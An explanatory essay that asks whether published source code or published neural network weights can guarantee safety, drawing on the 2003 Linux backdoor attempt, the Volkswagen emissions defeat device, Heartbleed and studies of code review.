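# Can open source code guarantee that software is safe, and does the same hold for neural network weights?

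## What does it mean to inspect a program or a neural network?

Source code is the text of a program as people write and edit it. Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute. The best-known example is the operating system Linux, which runs most web servers and, as Android, most phones. Advocates have long argued that openness makes software safer. They say that if anyone can read a program, somebody will find its faults and hidden tricks, and the public need not take the maker's or a regulator's word that it is safe.

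Companies that publish AI models now make the same argument. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, cited Linux as a precedent for the company's Llama models and suggested that open models may be safer than closed ones, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) recount in *Open-Access AI*. But these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusted automatically. It is not obvious that a reader can learn as much from these numbers as a programmer can from source code.

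### From source code to a running program

A processor executes only machine code, a sequence of bytes in which each short group stands for one elementary operation, such as adding two numbers. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code, and the resulting file is called the binary.

A set of course slides, the University of Washington's *Machine Code & C* (2016), follows a function small enough to show whole. (A function is a named piece of a program that other pieces can use.) This one has the name `sumstore`. It receives two whole numbers, x and y, and an address in the computer's memory, dest. In the programming language C its body has two lines:

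```
long t = x + y;
*dest = t;
```

The upper line adds the numbers and gives the result the name t. The lower line writes t into memory at the address. The compiler turns this into three instructions, which take up seven bytes:

| Instruction | Bytes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `addq %rdi, %rsi` | 48 01 fe | adds x to y |
| `movq %rsi, (%rdx)` | 48 89 32 | writes the sum at the address |
| `ret` | c3 | returns to the code that called the function |

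The machine code doesn't contain the name t or record that x is a number and dest is an address. Machine code has no data types, as Keppler and Alonso teach their Stanford students in *Introduction to Assembly*. A disassembler can turn the bytes back into instructions like those in the left-hand column, but it cannot recover the names and types that the compiler discarded.

A compiler can correctly translate the same source code in more than one way. Keppler and Alonso print two compiled forms of a function that adds up a list of numbers. One has ten instructions in 28 bytes and the other has nine in 27, and both work. A different compiler version or different settings can change the output, so a mismatch between two binaries does not prove that anyone tampered with either. After compilation, the linker joins the function to libraries of code that other people wrote, some of it only when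 the program starts, so someone who has read `sumstore` has read only a small part of what will run.

Configuration data enters later still. Imagine a hospital infusion pump that uses `sumstore` to add each dose to the day's total, then compares the total with a daily maximum read from a settings file. That maximum is in neither the source code nor the binary, so if a technician types 5,000 instead of 50, the pump becomes dangerous while both stay the same. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call this a configuration fault in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004).

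### Bugs, backdoors and specifications

A bug is a mistake in a program. In the imaginary pump, `sumstore` contains one. Eight bytes can hold whole numbers up to about nine quintillion, and when a sum exceeds that, the processor's add instruction wraps round to a negative number, which is below the daily maximum. No real dose comes close to that limit, so the bug could go untriggered for the pump's whole working life. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant until some input activates it.

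A vulnerability is a fault that someone can exploit to make a system do harm. The wrap-around becomes a vulnerability if the pump accepts dose figures over the hospital network, because an intruder can then send a figure large enough to make the total negative.

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately added to a program and hid, and that they can set off by a condition they know. (The US standards institute NIST defines it more narrowly in its glossary, as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system.) In November 2003 someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that the lines looked like a routine check, part of which tested whether a user's identity number was zero, the administrator's number. In C a test for equality takes two equals signs. The added code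 had only one, so it set the number to zero instead of testing it, and any program that made a particular nonsensical request would have gained full control of the machine. A programmer could have made the same mistake by accident, so the code alone could not show whether this was a bug or a deliberate backdoor. A developer discovered it by noticing that the change had no record of approval.

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, against which people can check it. One specification for the pump might be "The total delivered in one calendar day must not exceed the maximum." A pump that obeyed it could still deliver the full daily maximum at ten to midnight and again at ten past, giving the patient two days' worth of the drug in twenty minutes. A reader who compares the code with the specification line by line will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in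 the specification. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault and add that people may recognise it only after the harm, from its consequences. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. By that definition, safety is a property of the pump in use on the ward, not of any text on its own.

NIST defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. It notes that people typically obtain assurance about a set of specific claims, using methods that produce credible evidence for them. Two independent reviews and ten thousand test runs would give some assurance that the pump stays within its daily maximum. A guarantee is assurance that rules out a stated failure under stated assumptions. An example would be a machine-checked proof, known as formal verification, that no sequence of doses can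 exceed the daily maximum if the processor works as documented and the clock is right. The midnight overdose would still be possible, because the proof covers only what the specification forbids.

### Who may look

People who want assurance about a program may have very different levels of access to it. With public source, anyone can read the code. In *Increased security through open source*, Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) define open source to mean that users may also modify and redistribute the code, and can rebuild the program from it. They admit that publishing the code does not ensure that anyone qualified will examine it.

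In a confidential inspection, the maker shows the source code to chosen reviewers under restrictions and publishes nothing. American voting machines are an example. Days after the Linux incident, the computer scientist Douglas Jones wrote to a mailing list that these machines relied on "closed-door source code examination" and that the examiners had to be ready for tricks just as subtle as that one (Jones, in *Thwarted Linux backdoor*). An international scheme called the Common Criteria also provides independent evaluation of closed products. Hoepman and Jacobs object that these evaluations are rare because they are so expensive, that they often assume settings a given customer does not use, and that each covers only one version of the software.

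Someone can test a program from outside, without its source code, by feeding in inputs and watching the outputs. `sumstore` takes two eight-byte numbers, which makes 2^128 possible pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. Someone who reads the three instructions knows the result for every pair within a minute, including the wrap-around. Anyone who wants to rule out a failure therefore has a strong reason to ask for the code.

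Closed code can still be inspected. Anyone with the binary can disassemble it or step through it with a debugger, and Hoepman and Jacobs point out that attackers find vulnerabilities this way relatively quickly. They argue that secrecy hurts the defender more than the attacker, because only the maker can fix the vulnerabilities that the attacker finds.

### Seeing a system and understanding it

Access decides who may look, and people easily take it for more than that. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the habit of equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and to govern it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has a more exact account of the gap. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves secrecy aside, along with the ignorance of lay people, and asks what remains opaque to skilled people who have the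 whole system in front of them. Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule by which the program gets from input to output. The pump keeps a running total and stops at a maximum.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that rule. The total sits in eight bytes, and `sumstore` updates it.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with that hardware and that data. On Tuesday night the settings file contained 5,000.

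Any of these can be present without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which calculation they wanted, but when they ran it through two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. After years of local patches that nobody can justify by theory, a climate model may no longer carry out the algorithm that its makers would describe. And when a telescope hangs from a high-altitude balloon, cosmic rays flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the data, a fault that nobody could find by reading the algorithm or the code.

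Publishing a program's code therefore makes functional and structural transparency possible, though achieving them takes work. It doesn't show what happens when the program runs on somebody else's machine. Creel also argues that being able to trace every step of a program isn't enough to understand it. Checking each step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and the checker might still not know how the steps together produce the result, as is normally the case with neural networks.

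### What a neural network consists of

The simplest neural network is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Its program multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is over a threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a perceptron might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1. If both weights are 0.6, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1 (the sum is then 1.2), so the network computes "and". If both weights are 1.2, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the network computes "or". The program is the same in both cases, so someone who read it without seeing the weights could not tell which of the two the network computes.

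A modern network arranges many such units in layers, and a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. The program that uses them is still short. It turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, adds up the products, and passes the results to the next layer, repeating the process until the last layer gives the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, the output is a score for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

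Training is the procedure that finds the weights, usually starting from random ones. The training software runs a forward pass on an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, measures how far the output was from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The developers choose the data, the arrangement of the layers and settings such as the size of each shift, but not the weights themselves. Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Nobel and colleagues give the example of engineers retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. Other people have changed the weights of Meta's model to make "badLlama", a version without its safeguards.

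An inspector of a neural network can therefore ask for the short program, the weights, and the data and procedure that produced the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure the pipeline and includes in it the code that filters the data, trains the model and evaluates it. Developers publish different combinations of these parts. When a company publishes none of them and only answers requests over the internet, its customers can only test the model from outside, by trying prompts, repeating published benchmarks, and looking for signs that the company has swapped one model for another without announcing it.

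An inspector who has the weights and one input can, at least for a smaller network, retrace the forward pass number by number and predict the output. Creel argues that this inspector still would not know why the network put a picture in one class and not another, or how much each unit contributed. People wrote the training algorithm and understand it, but the rule that training produced is a different algorithm, which nobody has stated. The network therefore lacks functional transparency, even though the inspector can see every number.

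Researchers at Google generated images of what an image-recognition network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell, and the dumbbells came with arms attached. No line of code was wrong. The researchers guessed that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The usual remedy is to retrain on better pictures, since no one can say which weights to edit. Creel adds that calling the arms an error took judgement, because dumbbells are made for arms to lift. There was no specification of "dumbbell" to settle the question.

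### Three claims about openness

The case for openness contains three claims of very different strength, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that a system with published code has fewer harmful faults, or gives the public better grounds for confidence, than the same system would if it were closed. This is a matter of degree, and the benefits must be weighed against the drawbacks. Hoepman and Jacobs expect that publishing the code of an existing system will at first make a successful attack more likely, and they base their case for openness on its long-run benefits.

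A stronger claim is that openness is necessary, meaning that no closed system can provide enough assurance. Hoepman and Jacobs defend a version of this claim when they call open source a necessary requirement for building more secure systems. A single closed program would count against it if inspectors had privately obtained evidence as good as open source would allow.

A regulator would be superfluous if openness were enough, so that once code is public, safety requires neither an inspector with special powers nor a proof. Evidence that openness helps does not show that it is enough. If volunteers find a backdoor in public code, openness has helped, but we still don't know how many others they missed or whether paid reviewers working in private would have found it too. Zingg and colleagues reject the claim for language models, arguing that users must still trust the developer to a significant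 degree even when it publishes the weights, the data and the pipeline.

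## Why would open source code make a regulator unnecessary?

Software controls brakes, pacemakers and aircraft, and in most cases nobody outside the company that made it is allowed to read it. Eben Moglen, a law professor at Columbia University and a campaigner for free software, thinks this is as reckless as letting builders install lifts that nobody can inspect. Software whose owner keeps the source code secret is called proprietary, and Moglen (2010) described it as "an unsafe building material" in his talk *When Software is in Everything*.

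Moglen argued that public inspectors can't check software as they check lifts. That spring, the US car safety regulator was investigating Toyotas that had sped up on their own. It admitted that it employed no engineer who could test Toyota's software independently, and it borrowed 50 from NASA. Five years later, its officials still acknowledged that they could not examine the code in modern cars, according to a New York Times article carried by the Malay Mail (2015). A new high-end car can contain 100 million lines of code. In a later panel discussion, the Software Freedom Law Center's *Software Governance and Automobiles*, Moglen said more generally that "the regulators will never employ enough people," which would leave civil society to find the faults.

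The public has more people to check software than an agency does. Moglen argued that if everyone on Earth knew the software that could kill their mother on her next flight was on the web, a remarkable number of talented people would look at it. When one of them fixes a fault, everybody gets the fix at almost no cost, so the regulator "gets a free ride".

Some evidence supports this. An article listed in the Center for Auto Safety's *Software & Electronics* points out that outsiders exposed General Motors' deadly ignition switches, a way to hack a Jeep remotely, and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. But the ignition fault was mechanical, and none of these outsiders had the manufacturer's source code. The examples show that outsiders are good at finding faults, but that is only half of what Moglen's argument requires.

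### Two older ideas

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if an enemy steals it, as long as the key stays secret. Hoepman and Jacobs point out that in Kerckhoffs's day a system's design and its implementation were nearly the same thing, but a modern program can follow an excellent design and still be full of mistakes. Security researchers widely accept Kerckhoffs's principle for designs but disagree about whether it extends to source code. Hoepman and Jacobs think it does.

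Kerckhoffs held that a good cipher should stay secure even when its design is public, but publishing a bad cipher doesn't make it a good one. Somebody still has to find the weakness. To argue that the public would, Moglen cited the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that a fault which baffles one reader will be obvious to another. Raymond called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Moglen conceded that it is "not a necessarily correct technical statement" but defended it as a social proposition, that the best way to inspect dangerous software is to let the whole of society do it.

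### What has to be true

For public reading to replace an inspector, five things have to be true of a dangerous fault:

1. The maker publishes the code.
2. Somebody competent reads the part that contains the fault.
3. That reader recognises the fault.
4. The published code is the code that runs in the product.
5. The discovery leads to a repair.

If each of these conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the public would get a repaired product 59 percent of the time.

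Some advocates of openness recognize that published source code might not match the software in use. April, a French association that promotes free software, wrote in *Volkswagen Debacle* that publishing the source would not have been enough. People would also need the legal right to take apart the software in the car to check that it matched.

Another argument for Moglen's conclusion doesn't depend on most of the list. If a company expects strangers to read its code, it may never put a cheat in it, whether or not anyone actually reads it. This argument from deterrence can succeed or fail independently of the argument from detection.

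### One owner in eleven million

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to pass emissions tests and then pollute far more on the road. About 11 million cars had the software. Moglen told the New York Times that if every buyer had been guaranteed the right to read the source code, 99 percent would never have read it, but one of the 11 million would have found the cheat. Volkswagen would then "have been caught in 2009, not 2015" (quoted in Currier, 2015, *Complex Car Software Becomes the Weak Spot Under the Hood*).

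A little probability shows how much this asks of the owners. Suppose that each owner has the same chance p of finding the cheat, and that one owner's success or failure makes no difference to another's. One owner misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n owners miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 11 million owners:

| Chance per owner | Expected number of finders | Chance that at least one finds it |
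|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 11 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.1 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.11 | 10% |

The condition in the middle row is easy to meet. Even if 99 percent of owners never look at the code, 110,000 do, and each of them needs only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The argument is attractive because it works even if very few owners read the code and almost all of those who do are incompetent.

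It still leaves Volkswagen a one in three chance of not being caught. The date is also optimistic, because the company sold these cars over several years. If a sixth of them had been on the road by the end of 2009, the chance that an owner had found the cheat by then would have been about 17 percent.

The assumption that owners' chances are independent is a more serious problem. Readers often miss a fault for the same reason, for example because the programmer disguised it well. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the disguise defeats every owner, and a 10 percent chance that it is poor enough to give each owner a one in a million chance of finding the cheat. The average owner's chance is still one in ten million, as in the middle row. But the chance that anyone finds the cheat is only about 10 percent, and it would stay there even if Volkswagen had sold a billion cars. In general,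 uncertainty about p that all the owners share can only lower the chance of detection for a given average p, because 1 − (1 − p)^n is a concave function of p.

Readers also affect one another. If each owner assumes that somebody else has already looked, p falls as n rises, and if it falls in proportion, extra owners add nothing. Cooperation raises the chance of detection, because readers who divide the code among themselves waste less effort, and one who publishes a suspicion gives the others a place to start. The chance of detection therefore depends more on how differently readers look and whether they organise than on how many people are allowed to read the code.

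### How investigators caught Volkswagen

People exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars' exhaust. In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American city schedule lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators publish these schedules so that anyone can repeat a test fairly, but that this also shows manufacturers exactly what a test looks like. Volkswagen's software recognised the schedule and kept the exhaust clean during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

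Volkswagen had a reason to want this. One way of cutting nitrogen oxides produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard required 120,000.

A non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, asked researchers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars in real driving, as Hackaday's *Ethics In Engineering* (2015) recounts. They found that cars which had passed the official test exceeded emissions limits on the road. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then pursued Volkswagen. In a Reuters report quoted by a commenter in *Internet of criminal things* (bronson, 2015), an official named Young recalled that one car ran more cleanly cold than warm,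 the opposite of every other car. According to the commenter, Volkswagen held out for more than a year.

This supports Moglen's belief that outsiders would find what the regulators had missed. But the outsiders did it without seeing any code, and a regulator had to extract the confession. The case also provides little evidence of how well a regulator with the source code would have done. In the Malay Mail article, the engineer Philip Koopman said that no one except the car companies was required to look at the code.

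### Was the cheat in the source code?

Contag and colleagues later worked out how the software operated, also without its source code. They disassembled the binary from the cars' engine computer, the Bosch EDC17, with the help of Bosch documents that car enthusiasts were trading online. They found no evidence that any carmaker had written code for this computer. Bosch wrote the code, and each carmaker adapted it to its models by setting calibration constants, which are numbers that adjust the software for a particular engine.

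Bosch's code for Volkswagen contained a block named "customer-specific acoustic condition". If the engine started when temperatures and air pressure were in an ordinary range, this block put the car into its clean mode. It then tracked the time and the distance travelled, and compared them with several pairs of curves. Each pair set the minimum and maximum distance that a car would have covered at each moment of an official test. Once the car was outside every pair, it could not be in any of those tests, and the software switched to its normal, dirtier mode. Among other things, this could change how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculation is one of the main ways of limiting nitrogen oxides.

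The code contained the comparison and the switch, but the curves and many of the engine settings that the switch chose between were calibration constants. Someone with only the source code would have seen that the software compared the car's journey with some limits and changed its behaviour depending on the result. They would have needed the constants to see that the limits traced the American city test. A carmaker could also disable a comparison by setting its constants to values that no journey could satisfy.

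The team wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for this mechanism in other engine software. They ran it on 963 files, and it finished analyzing 924 (926 according to their introduction). It flagged 406 as containing a potential defeat device, the legal term for a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of these. In the other 73, the mechanism was present, but the constants disabled every pair. Similarly, the code allowed the test detector to influence exhaust recirculation in at least 268 files, and with the constants set as they were, it did so in 247.

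Moglen could easily reply that the maker should publish the constants too. They are ordinary data, and anyone can plot a curve next to a published test schedule. CurveDiff did much the same thing in less than two minutes per file on average. But a law that required only source code would have let Volkswagen comply while withholding the constants, which were the most incriminating part.

It is harder to say whether a reader would have recognised the cheat. In an article carried by the Malay Mail, the security researcher Thomas Dullien said that anyone who looked at the code would have "easily spotted" it. Bosch's documentation gives some reason for doubt, because the diagram of the acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of 8,771, under a name that suggests engine noise. Tuners shared such documents, and no tuner seems to have exposed the fraud before the road tests did, although it is unclear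 when the documents began to circulate or whether anyone had studied that page.

Engine software also contains innocent rules that resemble cheating. A car may rev its engine at a red light to keep its catalytic converter hot, and the law allows a maker to relax emission controls to prevent damage or to start the engine. Contag and colleagues describe how, in the early 1990s, General Motors made Cadillacs burn a richer mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide above the legal limit. Official testers missed it because they left the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine. A programmer who read that rule would have seen a sensible repair, unless they also knew how the government ran its tests.

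Other cheats are less subtle. The same team found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test. Bosch's document for that car has separate blocks for "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". Dullien's confidence seems justified in this case, but CurveDiff would have missed the cheat because the Fiat software used only a clock and a fuel total, with no curves to detect.

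### Would Volkswagen have dared?

Moglen's argument from deterrence is simpler. He told the columnist Jim Dwyer that if Volkswagen had known every customer could read the code, "the certainty of getting caught would terrify them", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Proprietary software is an unsafe building material. You can't inspect it* (2015). Suppose a company gains G from cheating, loses L if it is caught, and believes the chance of being caught is d. It should expect to lose by cheating when d × L is greater than G. The scandal cost Volkswagen about $25 billion, according to the title of *How VW Paid $25 Billion for ‘Dieselgate’ — and Got Off Easy* (Parloff, 2018). At d = 67 percent the expected loss would have been nearly $17 billion, and even at 10 percent it would have been $2.5 billion. Since d is only the company's belief, the threat could work even if no owner ever read the code.

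Hoepman and Jacobs also expect programmers who publish their code to write it more cleanly and test it better, because others would respect them less for sloppy work.

But a company is made up of many people with different interests. Parloff reports that prosecutors identified more than 40 people involved in the scheme, at Volkswagen and Bosch and in at least four cities. It may have begun with a few engineers who were afraid to tell their superiors that they could not meet both the company's goals and the law. An engineer in that position can worry more about an angry boss this week than about shareholders losing billions years later.

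Scrutiny can also lead a company to improve its cheat. In December 2014, when California was already investigating, Volkswagen released engine software with an extra check, which Contag and colleagues reconstructed. For some of the curves, the software now treated turning the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees for about a second as proof that the car was not on a test stand. Pressure from investigators had not been enough to make Volkswagen stop, but this doesn't refute Moglen, since the company could still count on its code staying secret.

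The security expert Bruce Schneier also wanted public source code, but warned in *Volkswagen and Cheating Software* (2015) that other companies would learn to "cheat smarter". The best method would be to disguise the cheat as a programming mistake. Products ship with thousands of genuine mistakes, so a company could publish all its code and, if someone noticed the cheat, apologise and correct it. The two lines that an intruder added to Linux in 2003 could also be taken for a mistake. Publishing the code makes such cheats more likely to be detected, but lowers the penalty because nobody can prove intent.

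Someone also has to impose the penalty. Volkswagen agreed to pay the US government $2.8 billion in criminal penalties alone. Without regulators and prosecutors, L would shrink to lost sales and private lawsuits. Moglen himself has little faith in lawsuits, which he thinks come after the harm and mostly "move money around between insurers".

### Is source code the right thing to ask for?

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) raise a more radical objection in *Accountable Algorithms*, that disclosure is the wrong demand. This group of computer scientists and lawyers wanted outsiders to be able to check that automated decisions, such as which tax returns to audit or who wins a visa lottery, followed the rules. They argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

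Their case against sufficiency starts with how hard code is to read. Experts missed one serious flaw in open code for two years, and an annual competition, the Underhanded C Contest, invites programmers to write malicious code that looks innocent to other programmers. By a theorem of the mathematician H. G. Rice, no automatic checker can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. (People can still establish a property of one particular program, especially if its authors designed it with that in mind, which is what Kroll and colleagues recommend.)

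Reading source code also can't show how somebody used the program. The code for a visa lottery may draw names at random, but a corrupt official can rerun it until a friend wins. And when a program learns a rule from data, as the perceptron does, the source code doesn't contain that rule.

Kroll and colleagues use cryptography to show that disclosure isn't necessary. A tax office has good reason to hide its rule for choosing audits, because tax cheats would adapt to it. But before it makes any decisions, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, a string of digits computed from the rule. Outsiders can't work out the rule from the string, and the office can't later substitute another rule without being found out. The office can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed rule produced a particular decision, without revealing the rule.

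These tools solve a different problem from the one Volkswagen posed. Its software applied the same illegal rule to every car that ran it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving a rule is applied consistently doesn't show that the rule is good. Somebody would still have had to see Volkswagen's rule or measure its effects. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, makes the related criticism that technical tools alone can't rule out bias, because it often comes from society rather than from code.

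Kroll and colleagues rate testing from outside as the least powerful way to evaluate software, because it tells an auditor little about inputs that nobody has tried. The official emissions tests failed for that reason. The road tests succeeded without access to the code because the researchers tried the inputs that mattered. The argument that open code is not sufficient is therefore strong, and the Volkswagen case supports it. The argument that open code is not necessary is weaker for safety than for fair procedure, although a regulator who saw the code and constants in private could have learned as much from them as the public could.

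### Who makes the maker publish?

Bradley Kühn also campaigns for free software and agrees that Volkswagen could not have hidden its cheat in software if every maker had to publish its code and all obeyed. In *How Would Software Freedom Have Helped With VW?*, Kühn (2015) asks what would have happened in the real world. Many open source licences would have let Volkswagen keep its own additions secret, but the GPL, which covers Linux, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code. So Kühn imagines that Volkswagen had built its cheat on Linux and illegally withheld the code.

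Kühn's own organisation, the Software Freedom Conservancy, was then the only one enforcing the GPL for Linux. It had three full-time staff and a backlog of hundreds of violations. After more than two years pursuing another carmaker, it still did not know which secret components were in that company's cars. Kühn concludes that a duty to publish achieves nothing "unless someone exercises the offers for source and looks at the details".

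A law requiring companies to publish their code would solve part of this problem. A government has more money than a charity to enforce it, and checking that a company has published its code takes far less expertise than reading the code. Moglen proposes such a law. When a listener in Edinburgh asked him about regulators, he said they must at least require makers to open all parts to inspection and let anybody fix a safety problem at any time. He still sees a need for regulation, but he wants the state to compel disclosure and leave most of the search for safety problems to the public.

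Moglen's demand that anyone be allowed to make repairs also creates a need for a regulator. In 2015 American researchers were asking for an exemption from copyright law so that they could examine car software. Carmakers objected, and so did the EPA, which feared that owners would reprogram their cars to beat the emission rules, according to the newspaper column excerpted in CUNY Academic Commons' *Volkswagen’s Diesel Fraud Makes Critic of Secret Code a Prophet*. The worry is reasonable, because a driver who found Volkswagen's cheat would have had little selfish reason to remove it. The pollution harmed mostly other people, and running cleanly could use more fuel. Moglen's volunteers, by contrast, read aircraft code because their own mothers may be on board. Moglen accepts that the law, including criminal law, may strictly control who installs changes in which devices.

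Another listener said that if a volunteer rewrote the software in a heating boiler's pump, someone would have to check that the new version was safe, and the volunteer would then face the same approval process as the manufacturer. Moglen answered that people don't have to use a fix they don't trust. He added that a regulator could issue authoritative versions of safety-critical software, and that he would not mind if the German government decided what went into the operating system of German cars.

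## Do many readers find the faults in a large program?

The public can find a dangerous fault only if someone competent reads the part of the program that contains it and recognises the fault. Reading a large program takes a long time. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, passed 40 million lines in early 2025. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) reports on 2,500 code reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco, in which programmers read each other's changes. In 87 percent of the reviews where they read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer faults per line than average.

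Reading the kernel's roughly 40 million lines once, at a careful 200 lines an hour, would take 200,000 hours, or 100 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The kernel had about 20 million lines in 2015, so it has grown by roughly 2 million a year. Five people would have to read full time just to keep up with that growth, and they would still miss every change to the older lines.

A thousand volunteers could read the whole kernel if each gave 200 hours, and for any one user, much of it is drivers for devices they don't own. So the arithmetic doesn't refute Moglen, but the volunteers would have to divide up the work. It also doesn't show how many faults they would notice in the lines they read.

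### How much one reader notices

In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. More experienced developers did not necessarily do better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the team's view that manual review can be impractical because it takes several people to find a vulnerability.

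That partly supports Raymond's "enough eyeballs", since one reader may catch what another missed. But it also matters what readers are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that developers were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability when asked to focus on security. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even one tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code. Most people who open a source file want to add a feature or find out why something crashed, so they are less likely to notice a vulnerability.

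In an earlier online experiment, 146 developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a common and supposedly easy mistake to spot. Sixty of them could not find it even after the researchers warned them about it.

### Many contributors, many reviewers

Nobody keeps a record of who reads open source code, so researchers count the people who change it or formally review it. Meneely and Williams (2009) counted the developers who had changed each file in Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Meneely later added two other open source programs to the analysis in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* and put the threshold for higher risk at about six developers.

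This finding is a reason not to treat a long list of contributors as a sign of safety, but it doesn't show that extra readers do harm. Contributors write code as well as read it, and each change can introduce a mistake. The files that attract many developers may also be the most complicated, or the ones security researchers study hardest.

Of the 10,454 kernel files that developers changed during the study period, 284 (less than 3 percent) had a known vulnerability. A volunteer who picked one of these files at random would therefore usually find no vulnerability, even with perfect judgement.

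A study of Chromium, the open source browser on which Google Chrome is based, comes closer to measuring readers. According to the summary in RIT's *Publications*, Meneely and colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that reached released versions. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the team accounted for file size, perhaps because developers ask for more reviewers when a change looks risky. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities, so reviewers' experience seems to matter more than their number.

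Another Chromium study on RIT's list found that the files with the most ordinary bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. This makes sense because users run into ordinary bugs by accident, while a vulnerability may need an input that no honest user would send. The finding undermines a common defence of "many eyes", that popular open source programs work well because users report bugs and somebody quickly fixes them. Those fixes can make a program very reliable in daily use and still leave it easy to attack.

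### How long faults survive

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated how long vulnerabilities remained in large open source projects before they were repaired. The average was about four years, with roughly two in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a fault's chance of being gone within the next year does not depend on its age. With a mean of four years, that chance is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22 percent, and about 8 percent of vulnerabilities last longer than ten years. If this is right, we learn little about any vulnerability still in a piece of code by knowing that the code has been public for a decade. The true average is probably longer than four years, because the researchers could only measure vulnerabilities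 that somebody had found.

OpenSSL also contained Heartbleed, the serious flaw that experts missed for two years. A computer can check that an encrypted connection is still open by sending a short message, which the other computer repeats back. The message states its own length, and OpenSSL used that figure without checking it. If the stated length was too long, the reply also included whatever came next in the replying computer's memory, which could include passwords or secret keys.

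One developer wrote this code, another reviewed it, and OpenSSL released it in March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimates that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public in April 2014. Many of these sites belonged to rich companies with skilled programmers and an obvious interest in reading the code, but each company could assume that somebody else had read it. Steve Marquess, who ran OpenSSL's foundation, wrote the same month that the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

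Heartbleed was not especially hard to find. A researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered it independently at about the same time. Raymond could fairly say that the bug was shallow once people looked, but for two years hardly anyone with the right skills examined the code.

### Why openness might make no difference

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used packages, some open and some closed, and found no significant difference in how severe they were. How well a maker repaired them depended more on its policy than on whether it published its code. This is weak evidence about whether many readers make a program safer, because the maker of a closed program can fix a fault without telling anyone, and a program with more readers will tend to have a longer list of published faults.

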